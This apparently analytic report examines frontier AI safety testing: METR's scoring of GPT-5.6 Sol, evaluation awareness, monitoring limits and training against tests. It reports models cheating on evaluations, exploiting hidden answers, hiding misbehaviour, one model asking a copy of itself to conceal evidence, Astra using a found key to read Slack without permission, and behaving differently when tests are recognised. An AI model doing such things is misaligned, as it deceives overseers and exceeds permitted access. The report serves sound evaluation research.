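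Gaikwad argues more broadly that whoever builds an automated test decides which harms to list. An automated attacker can search that list faster than people can, but it doesn't detect when a harm is missing. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, worked from a fixed set of eight questions. Gaikwad compares this to pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, for whom they worked well. Doctors later found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

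Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers fix such problems after users report them, but points out that AI incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. The people who could fix a harm that occurs in Yoruba are therefore less likely to hear about it.

Users also differ in age from the people who write the tests. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers evaluate models as if every user were a typical adult. They identify five traits that affect how a model's behaviour leads to injury, including a person's ability to understand what the system is, to stop using it, and to commit money or make medical decisions on its advice. Four of the five raise the risk for people over 65, more than at any other age.

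Their evidence is a collection of incidents, such as one in 2021 when a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Several involve older products or insurers' software rather than frontier models, so they do not establish what frontier developers fail to test. On children, the charge is out of date for at least one company, because OpenAI tested Astra's responses to under-18s in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. It also ran long simulated conversations with users in distress, because some problems emerge only after many exchanges. The charge fits better for older people, for whom OpenAI describes no comparable test.

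### Models in use before release

Developers' own staff use new models before the public does, and a test timed for release comes too late for anything that goes wrong in the meantime. OpenAI tightened its rules after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Astra had to pass new alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, and OpenAI paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards. (Anthropic likewise found a coverage gap in its own tests only after its models had broken into real systems.)

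OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave when its employees used it. It took 54,218 tasks from past coding sessions, let Astra continue each one with simulated tools, and had an automated monitor look for misconduct. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it, without asking, to read Slack messages.

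This method has an advantage over purpose-built tests because real work contains situations that no test writer would think of. But the monitor still has to detect the misconduct, and it sorts what it finds into 11 categories that OpenAI chose. OpenAI cautions that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it, because the public uses the model differently.

### Tests with and without safeguards

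Developers can test a model before adding safeguards to learn what it could do if they failed, and after adding them to learn whether they work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported results from only one of these two kinds of test. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had reported on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but not on how well its safeguards worked. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

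To show why tests of both knowledge and refusals matter, Bowen and colleagues first asked four models harmless-looking questions about chemistry with dangerous uses. They then turned the questions into requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A knowledge test alone would have missed that difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 per cent, so it would have matched o1 on a test of refusals alone. But it answered only 45 per cent of the chemistry questions correctly, so o1 would be more useful to an attacker who got past the safeguards.

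These models are old, and OpenAI tested Astra much more fully. It measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the filters used in its products, and had outside teams attack the model with the filters on. But it ran some other tests only with safeguards or only without them. It ran its under-18 tests only with the protections for teenagers in place, so readers cannot tell how Astra would respond to a 15-year-old whom the system mistook for an adult. It left out the surrounding safeguards when it tested whether Astra respects restrictions, which makes the test of the model stricter but doesn't show how the product behaves.

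Training a model to refuse can also lower its score on a test of what it knows. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions and a threshold of 80 per cent. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63 per cent, but it refused or gave guarded answers to another 16. OpenAI counted all 16 as correct to get an upper bound of 90 per cent. Astra got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86 per cent, so if it had done equally well on the 16, it would have exceeded the threshold.

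### How much the reports disclose

Outsiders can find problems like these only where developers describe their tests well. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed the descriptions of chemical and biological tests in the 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a reporting standard that they and others had developed in consultation with people in government, universities and AI companies.

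STREAM's 28 criteria cover how a test relates to a threat, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers handled elicitation, how the model and human experts scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They then sent the scores to the companies for comment.

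For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met the standard. For another eight, the best report met it only in part, and for the remaining seven, no report met even the minimum. Individual tests met fewer criteria than the reports did collectively. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its test on laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on weapons. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The reports also had different strengths. For example, only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology scores, though it left out human scores.

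Such omissions can change what a result seems to mean. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. OpenAI also tested o3 on the easier version, in which a model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59 per cent on it, which suggested no progress. On the harder version, which requires every correct answer and no wrong ones, SecureBio measured 44 per cent for o3 and 35 per cent for o1.

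No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last of these omissions, and the comparison, which used a published checklist, supports him. The comparison covered three companies that were among the most open at the time, so others were probably worse. It also left out red-teaming and trials with human participants, which supplied some of the best evidence in the reports. A low score means that a company described a test badly, but the company may still have run it well.

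OpenAI has since fixed some of these problems. For Astra, it used the harder virology test and published the human score from which it derived its threshold. The human score was 31 per cent, and Astra scored 56 per cent. OpenAI now gives a threshold for each biology test, but not the number of thresholds a model would have to pass to count as Critical.

### Whether outsiders could repeat the tests

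Even when a developer describes a test well, nobody else may be able to run it. This problem has become more serious because the tests are harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become more difficult, since models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

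In most of science, researchers catch faulty measurements by repeating them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that anyone can check a minor AI result on a public test set, but developers often publish too little for anyone to check a claim that a model is safe enough to release. They cite the AI Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard on which companies averaged 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

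In May 2026, they proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list each safety claim and the material needed to check it. Authors would release that material if it was safe to publish. Otherwise, a confidential panel would examine it and publish a statement on whether it supports the claim. If even the panel could not see the material, authors could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

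Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious paper. It publishes the evidence that training raised refusals on a public test from 71 to 94 per cent. The panel sees the 2,400 private prompts behind the paper's claim that the model stays below a weapons threshold. The paper also reports that 90 days of monitoring found no escalating incidents, but outsiders cannot check this, so it cannot count as a reason for release.

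The main objection to publication is that some tests have to stay secret. Publishing them could help attackers, as with the biology results that Anthropic withheld. It can also spoil a test, because once the questions enter training data, a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI suspects something similar in one of its cyber tests, which uses known flaws in a browser component and on which Astra scored 100 per cent. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one from a later year.

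Both concerns are real, but they justify less secrecy than developers practise. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the sensitive details removed, which would show readers what kind of knowledge a test measures while revealing very little. Developers can also replace questions that models may have seen, as OpenAI did when it built a second version of its cyber test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. A developer could publish harmless tests once it retires them, since it no longer needs to keep them out of training data.

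Confidential review of truly dangerous material already happens in a limited form. OpenAI withheld the three attack scenarios it uses to check its biological safeguards, but showed them to outside parties it chose for feedback. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a review panel limited to staff of government AI institutes and academics with no ties to the developer. They would exclude anyone who had worked with the developer in the previous five years. They acknowledge that few qualified people would remain, and suggest starting with at most five papers a year.

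A bigger weakness is that developers publish their most important safety claims themselves, in system cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to want the credibility of peer review, but a company can release a model without it. A conference can only refuse a paper, whereas California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act directly require developers to report.

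## METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when outsiders run a test themselves, they may get no usable result. In June 2026, METR used its early access to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to begin running its standard suite of software tasks. Sol cheated so often that METR could not establish how capable it was. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, Sol had an even chance of completing jobs that take a person either about a day and a half or nearly seven weeks.

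### How a time horizon works

METR uses its suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure because models were outgrowing ordinary tests too quickly for anyone to compare old models with new ones. On this scale, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 had one of 110 minutes.

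METR starts by paying experienced engineers to do the tasks as fast as they can. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the task counts as 4 hours long.

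The model then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the task's length changes the exponent by the same amount.

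Suppose a model succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, while task length doubles four times. The odds therefore halve each time task length doubles, which makes *b* about 0.69. They are even at four hours, which is the model's horizon. The curve also predicts 67 per cent success on two-hour tasks and 33 per cent on eight-hour tasks.

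A model with a four-hour horizon still fails half the time on four-hour tasks. In the example, it reaches 80 per cent reliability only on one-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. A model's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

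A time horizon can support a safety judgement when the measurement works. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged that the gain followed the existing trend, which supported its view that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

### Three scores for the same attempts

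METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. Sol, for example, obtained information about hidden checks on its work in one task and the expected answer in another. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

METR looks for cheating with automated searches and human reviewers, and normally counts it as failure. For Sol, METR (2026) published the results of three different treatments:

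| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model with the four-hour horizon shows how scoring alone can do this. Say it made 20 attempts at the 16-hour tasks, and succeeded honestly in 4, failed honestly in 8 and cheated in 8. If the cheats count as failures, it succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, and its horizon is still four hours. If the testers discard the cheats, it succeeded in 4 of 12, and the horizon rises to about six hours. If the cheats count as successes, it succeeded in 12 of 20, and the curve is so flat that it doesn't fall to one half until about 50 hours, three times the length of the longest task.

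Each treatment makes an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheats as failures assumes that it would have failed, though it may have been able to do some of the tasks and cheated because it was quicker. Counting them as successes assumes that a model that found the answer could also have done the work. Discarding them assumes that the tasks it cheated on were otherwise like the rest. Discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

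METR usually gives a model no credit for breaking the rules. This is strict for ranking models but lenient for a safety test, because it produces the lowest of the three estimates of what the model can do. A developer arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs an upper limit. Even as a lower limit, 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success.

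A model that cheats by finding a flaw in a test environment has shown some ability to hack, however the testers score it. The cheating is much weaker evidence about whether the model could complete a long engineering project, where there is usually no hidden answer to find.

The same problem had already come up on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives METR's preliminary figures for that model as 5.7 hours under the normal rules and 13 hours with cheating allowed. If those figures are right, the way METR treated cheating changed the estimate about twofold for GPT-5.4 and more than twentyfold for Sol. METR had revised or removed some tasks in January, partly because they were easy to cheat on. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so different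 instructions might have produced a more usable result.

### Too few long tasks

A model as capable as Sol would have been hard to measure even if it hadn't cheated. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than Sol's interval when its cheats count as failures. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to the task suite being nearly saturated (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, the results no longer show clearly at what task length its success rate falls to one half.

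Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model cheats on two of those five tasks, METR loses much of its evidence at that length.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the lengths of the others. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's intervals ignore this uncertainty by treating every length as exact. He also thinks the times are too long, because METR's staff solved a small set of problems from METR's own code 5 to 18 times faster than the engineers METR had hired. METR says that a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for someone new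 to the project, such as a freelancer. This answers the objection that the times are wrong, but readers are still liable to misunderstand the figure.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) added the missing uncertainty to the calculation. The intervals widened by only 14 per cent, although Witkin had expected the uncertainty to be enormous. But ErnestScribbler also found that a consistent error in the human times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3 if it were as large as the usual difference between two people.

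The two higher estimates for Sol also rely on extending the curve past the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for models by the same amount. The assumption held fairly well overall but failed between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. They see no reason to expect it to hold for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it doesn't, a figure such as 270 hours has little meaning even for a model that never cheats.

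Prompts, tools and the choice of tasks also affect the result. On the same tasks, METR measured o3's horizon at 94 minutes with one set of testing software and 78 with another, and the difference in o3's scores was too large to be explained by chance. The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. When METR introduced the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and the horizon of one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent.

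Testers must also decide how much computation a model may use before they stop it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published in June 2026 by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at UK AISI, reports tests of up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The researchers gave the models more tokens, ways to condense earlier work so that they could keep going, and repeated chances to submit an answer. They found that tests with a fixed allowance can systematically underestimate what models can do.

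Token limits affect time horizons in particular because, as The Decoder reported, tasks that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. A limit that makes no difference to a ten-minute task can therefore cause a model to fail a ten-hour one. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit, so one that was adequate for last year's models may hide part of the improvement since then. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. In an earlier study of hacking tasks, UK AISI found that attempts with a generous limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 each on average; the expense comes from the number of tasks and repeats.

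METR's time horizons overstate a model's ability if people familiar with the work would be faster, and understate it if models need more computing than they had in the tests. There is no reason to think that these errors cancel out.

### Why METR still placed Sol below Critical

METR concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research.

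The trend gives a rough idea of what to expect. METR's current suite implies that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the best models should have reached somewhere between 23 and 32 hours by late June. A horizon of 270 hours would have put Sol about nine months ahead of even the faster trend. The trend is also more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler varied the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. (Witkin disputes this too, because models may have seen the answers to some tasks in training, and because specialists might shorten the long tasks more than the short ones.)

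But a trend describes past models, and the point of testing a new model before release is to find out whether it is an exception. If one release in 20 were a dangerous leap, someone who relied on the trend would miss it, despite being right about the other 19.

OpenAI's benchmark scores could have revealed a leap, but OpenAI was reporting on its own model and METR did not name the benchmarks, so readers cannot check the scores. If Sol also cheated on those benchmarks and OpenAI counted the cheats as successes, the scores were too high, which makes modest scores more reassuring. Saturation is a greater danger than cheating, because a benchmark on which every leading model does well would not show that one of them had leapt ahead.

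METR's judgement was still probably right, because the threshold was far off. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check, while research also involves choosing which problems are worth working on, so even a model with a genuine 270-hour horizon might be unable to run a research programme. But METR could have reached the same conclusion from the trend and OpenAI's scores, without running its own suite. This reasoning will weaken as the best models approach the threshold, because a model only slightly better than the last could then cross it.

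### Whether visible misbehaviour is reassuring

METR did find that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, both in METR's tests and in incidents inside OpenAI. OpenAI's report on Sol also described such behaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks, Sol acted in a way that a sensible user would probably not expect and would firmly oppose. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and inventing research results.

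METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour. It took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically seeks power or only pretends to share its developer's aims. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring the model closely when its own staff used it, sharing the incidents it found with METR, and avoiding training against the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. A model penalised for what it writes there may learn to leave its intentions out.

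A monitor can only report the incidents it is able to catch. One that detects nine in ten clumsy violations and one in ten careful ones will produce a long list of clumsy violations that looks much the same whether or not careful ones also occurred. So the evidence shows that OpenAI was looking and was willing to report what it found, but we can infer little from it about how well OpenAI would detect a model that was trying hard to hide.

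A better version of METR's argument is that a model good at hiding a dangerous aim would have reason to avoid cheating in plain view, because that draws attention. Sol's clumsy cheating is therefore some evidence against a hidden plan, but the evidence is limited, because a model could be careless about cheating in a test and careful about something else. METR also reported that Sol reasoned about the test environment, and that in one kind of incident it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, which could mean that it noticed less or that it disclosed less.

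Nor does detecting misbehaviour always prevent harm, as Sol's part in the break-in at Hugging Face shows.

METR added a warning that if future models misbehave much less, it might become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. This warning follows from METR's reassurance, although it can look as if METR would treat any result as confirming its view. If visible misbehaviour is evidence that monitoring works, then its absence must be at least slight evidence that monitoring doesn't work. But successful safety training would also make visible misbehaviour disappear.

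Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 80 of the incidents. With the next model, the monitor catches 10. The reported figures would be the same whether the new model misbehaved only 12 or 13 times and the monitor is as good as ever, or the model misbehaved 100 times and hid 90 of the incidents.

When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with Sol and Astra, its monitor raised fewer than half as many serious flags for Astra. The drop may be a real improvement, but the count alone cannot establish that. Planting misbehaviour that resembles the hidden kind and measuring how much of it the monitor finds would provide better evidence. METR says that outsiders cannot settle the matter with a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had no such access to OpenAI's systems for this evaluation, which it carried out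 under a confidentiality agreement.

### Newer models

METR returned to public models in November with a suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, the highest estimate for Sol, Astra's predecessor, looks even less plausible at nearly seven weeks, although the two suites differ.

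METR also set tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Because people judge the work, a model cannot pass by finding a hidden answer, which was one of the problems with Sol. However, these tasks take longer to mark, and the results depend on the markers' taste. The findings support METR's view that Sol could not fully automate AI research, since models were still failing at part of that work five months later.

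Companies' data on their own work also suggest that benchmark horizons overstate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured internally with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of horizon do not measure quite the same thing, because real work is messier than METR's tasks and some of it may be impossible for anyone. A developer would still be unwise to substitute one for the other.

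Other tests are also saturating. In *Think Fast*, researchers measured models' time horizons when they don't write out their reasoning, and predicted that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored close to the maximum on the same test suite in 2026, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

METR has also tried a method that relies less on tasks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. A model cannot saturate this kind of assessment, and cheating on a set of test tasks would matter much less. But METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and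 Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, whereas in the Sol evaluation they could see how far apart the three estimates were.

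## Alignment tests and models that recognise them

Alignment evaluations can mislead in a different way from METR's capability tests, because a model may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. This is now a practical concern because frontier models often recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system cards contain much evidence on the problem, since the company checks both how its models behave and whether they suspect they are being tested.

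### How Anthropic audits a model

Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit in which one AI model investigates another. To test Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic used an earlier model, Mythos 5, and a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 as investigators. The investigator starts from one of about 2,100 scenarios, most written by people. It plays the user, sets the instructions for the model being tested, and either makes up the results of that model's actions or connects it to a real but isolated computer. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. Mythos 5 then scores each of about 4,100 sessions on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user, helping with fraud, or acting without a required human approval.

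In one session, the investigator played a person who came to depend heavily on the model over many simulated months of conversation. On the surface, the model handled this well, declining to make major life decisions for the person and repeatedly pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life.

The scores are averages over scenarios that Anthropic chose partly to provoke bad behaviour, so they do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on tests someone built. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

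Other developers take different approaches. OpenAI replays past coding tasks, as it did with Astra, and also uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In 2025, Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had the abilities a deceptive model would need, such as understanding its own situation and evading oversight. This was another inability argument, which no longer holds once models acquire those abilities.

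### How often models suspect a test

The easiest sign of recognition to count is a model's statement, in its answer or chain of thought, that it may be in a test. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for this reason. The tests were variants of three scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), explained that the model had clearly recognised all three and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies.

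Such statements are an unreliable guide because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model voiced suspicion less often than Opus 4.5 but could still often tell tests from real use. He predicted that later models would get better at this and mention it less. They have not consistently mentioned it less. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than earlier models.

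A model can also recognise the specific test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers.

Researchers have to look inside a model to detect suspicions it doesn't express. Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces an English description of the model's internal activity at one point in a text. When Anthropic applied it to the conversation with the dependent user, the descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated" and "reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned a test or a grader. The possibility of a test appeared in the model's visible reasoning only much later, and only briefly.

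Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of audit transcripts, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card from April 2026. For its newer models, Anthropic reports a stricter measure, which scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript scores 6 or more if the internal descriptions connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The share of such transcripts was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, the newest model, which Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

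These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), who finds Anthropic's account of them confusing and incomplete. They also depend on the judgements of three AI models, one describing the internal activity, another investigating and a third assigning the score. The upward trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one percentage.

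Models also reason about graders during training. Anthropic used another model to check Mythos 5.1's training for reasoning about a grader that the instructions had not mentioned. Such reasoning appeared in most of the long coding exercises at the start of reinforcement learning, and in about 5 per cent of the alignment and harmlessness exercises at the end of training. Anthropic is more worried about the second result, though the figure is lower, because a model that expects an alignment grader might learn to behave well only for graders.

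### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Alignment tests can still be informative about a model that recognises them, if it would behave the same way without recognising them. Researchers can check this by suppressing the recognition. They compare the model's internal activity on texts that do and do not suggest a test, identify the pattern that distinguishes the two, and repeat the alignment tests while subtracting that pattern from the model's activity. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour increased in some conditions, although the model still generally behaved at least as well as its predecessors.

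For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested, along with tests of deception, flattery and biology knowledge. The biology test is useful because a higher score would suggest that the model had been holding back, and a lower one that the intervention had damaged it. The main difficulty with such experiments is that a model might misbehave more simply because the intervention has damaged it.

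It is simpler to do the opposite and tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) did this with a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave, by adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

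This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of honeypots, yet still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to Fable 5.2 recognising honeypots better.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect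 descriptions of the objective shifted the rate substantially in opposite directions.

These results seem to conflict with peralice's, but the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also stated what the benchmark measured. Both experiments fit the idea that a model's behaviour depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

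Recognising a test can also make a model look worse, because the model may misbehave when it believes the setting is fake. In some Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the internal descriptions suggested that the model thought the setting was fake and knew the test was about refusals or unauthorised actions, but it still misbehaved. Such failures look harmless if the setting really is fake, but a model can mistake a real setting for a fake one, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into real systems.

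To correct its results for recognition, a developer therefore needs to know how often a model recognises the tests and how its behaviour changes when it does. Adding a fixed margin will not work. Suppose a model cheats on 34 per cent of the tasks it takes for real and 7 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 20.5 per cent instead of the true 34. If recognition makes the model more reckless, the measured rate will be too high. This is why cheema objects that Anthropic reports the 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 but gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

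### When training makes a pass less informative

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a separate problem in 2025, after reading the system card for Claude 4. Anthropic had run the same tests on many versions of the model and used the results to guide its training. A developer that keeps training until the model passes will end up with a model that passes, whatever its real tendencies. nostalgebraist wondered whether the system card would have looked much the same if the model were deceptive.

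Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidate models are misaligned, and that aligned models pass the tests 90 per cent of the time and misaligned ones 30 per cent. Then 720 aligned models and 60 misaligned ones pass, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. If the developer trains on the tests until misaligned models also pass 90 per cent of the time, 180 of the 900 models that pass are misaligned. The chance that a passing model is misaligned is then 20 per cent, the same as for an untested model.

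Repeated attempts do some of the same damage even if the model learns nothing from the tests. Suppose each small adjustment to a model leaves its tendencies alone but gives it another independent chance to pass, and the developer allows up to five attempts:

| What the developer does | Good models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
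| Tests each model once | 90% | 30% | About 8% |
| Allows up to five attempts | Almost 100% | 83% | About 17% |
| Trains on the tests | 90% | 90% | 20% |

Training may also fix the problem. If it makes half of the misaligned models aligned and teaches the other half to pass, only one model in ten is misaligned. But one in ten of the models that pass is misaligned too, so a pass adds no information. Any confidence in the models would have to come from evidence that the training works. A developer could therefore make people safer and still be unable to show it.

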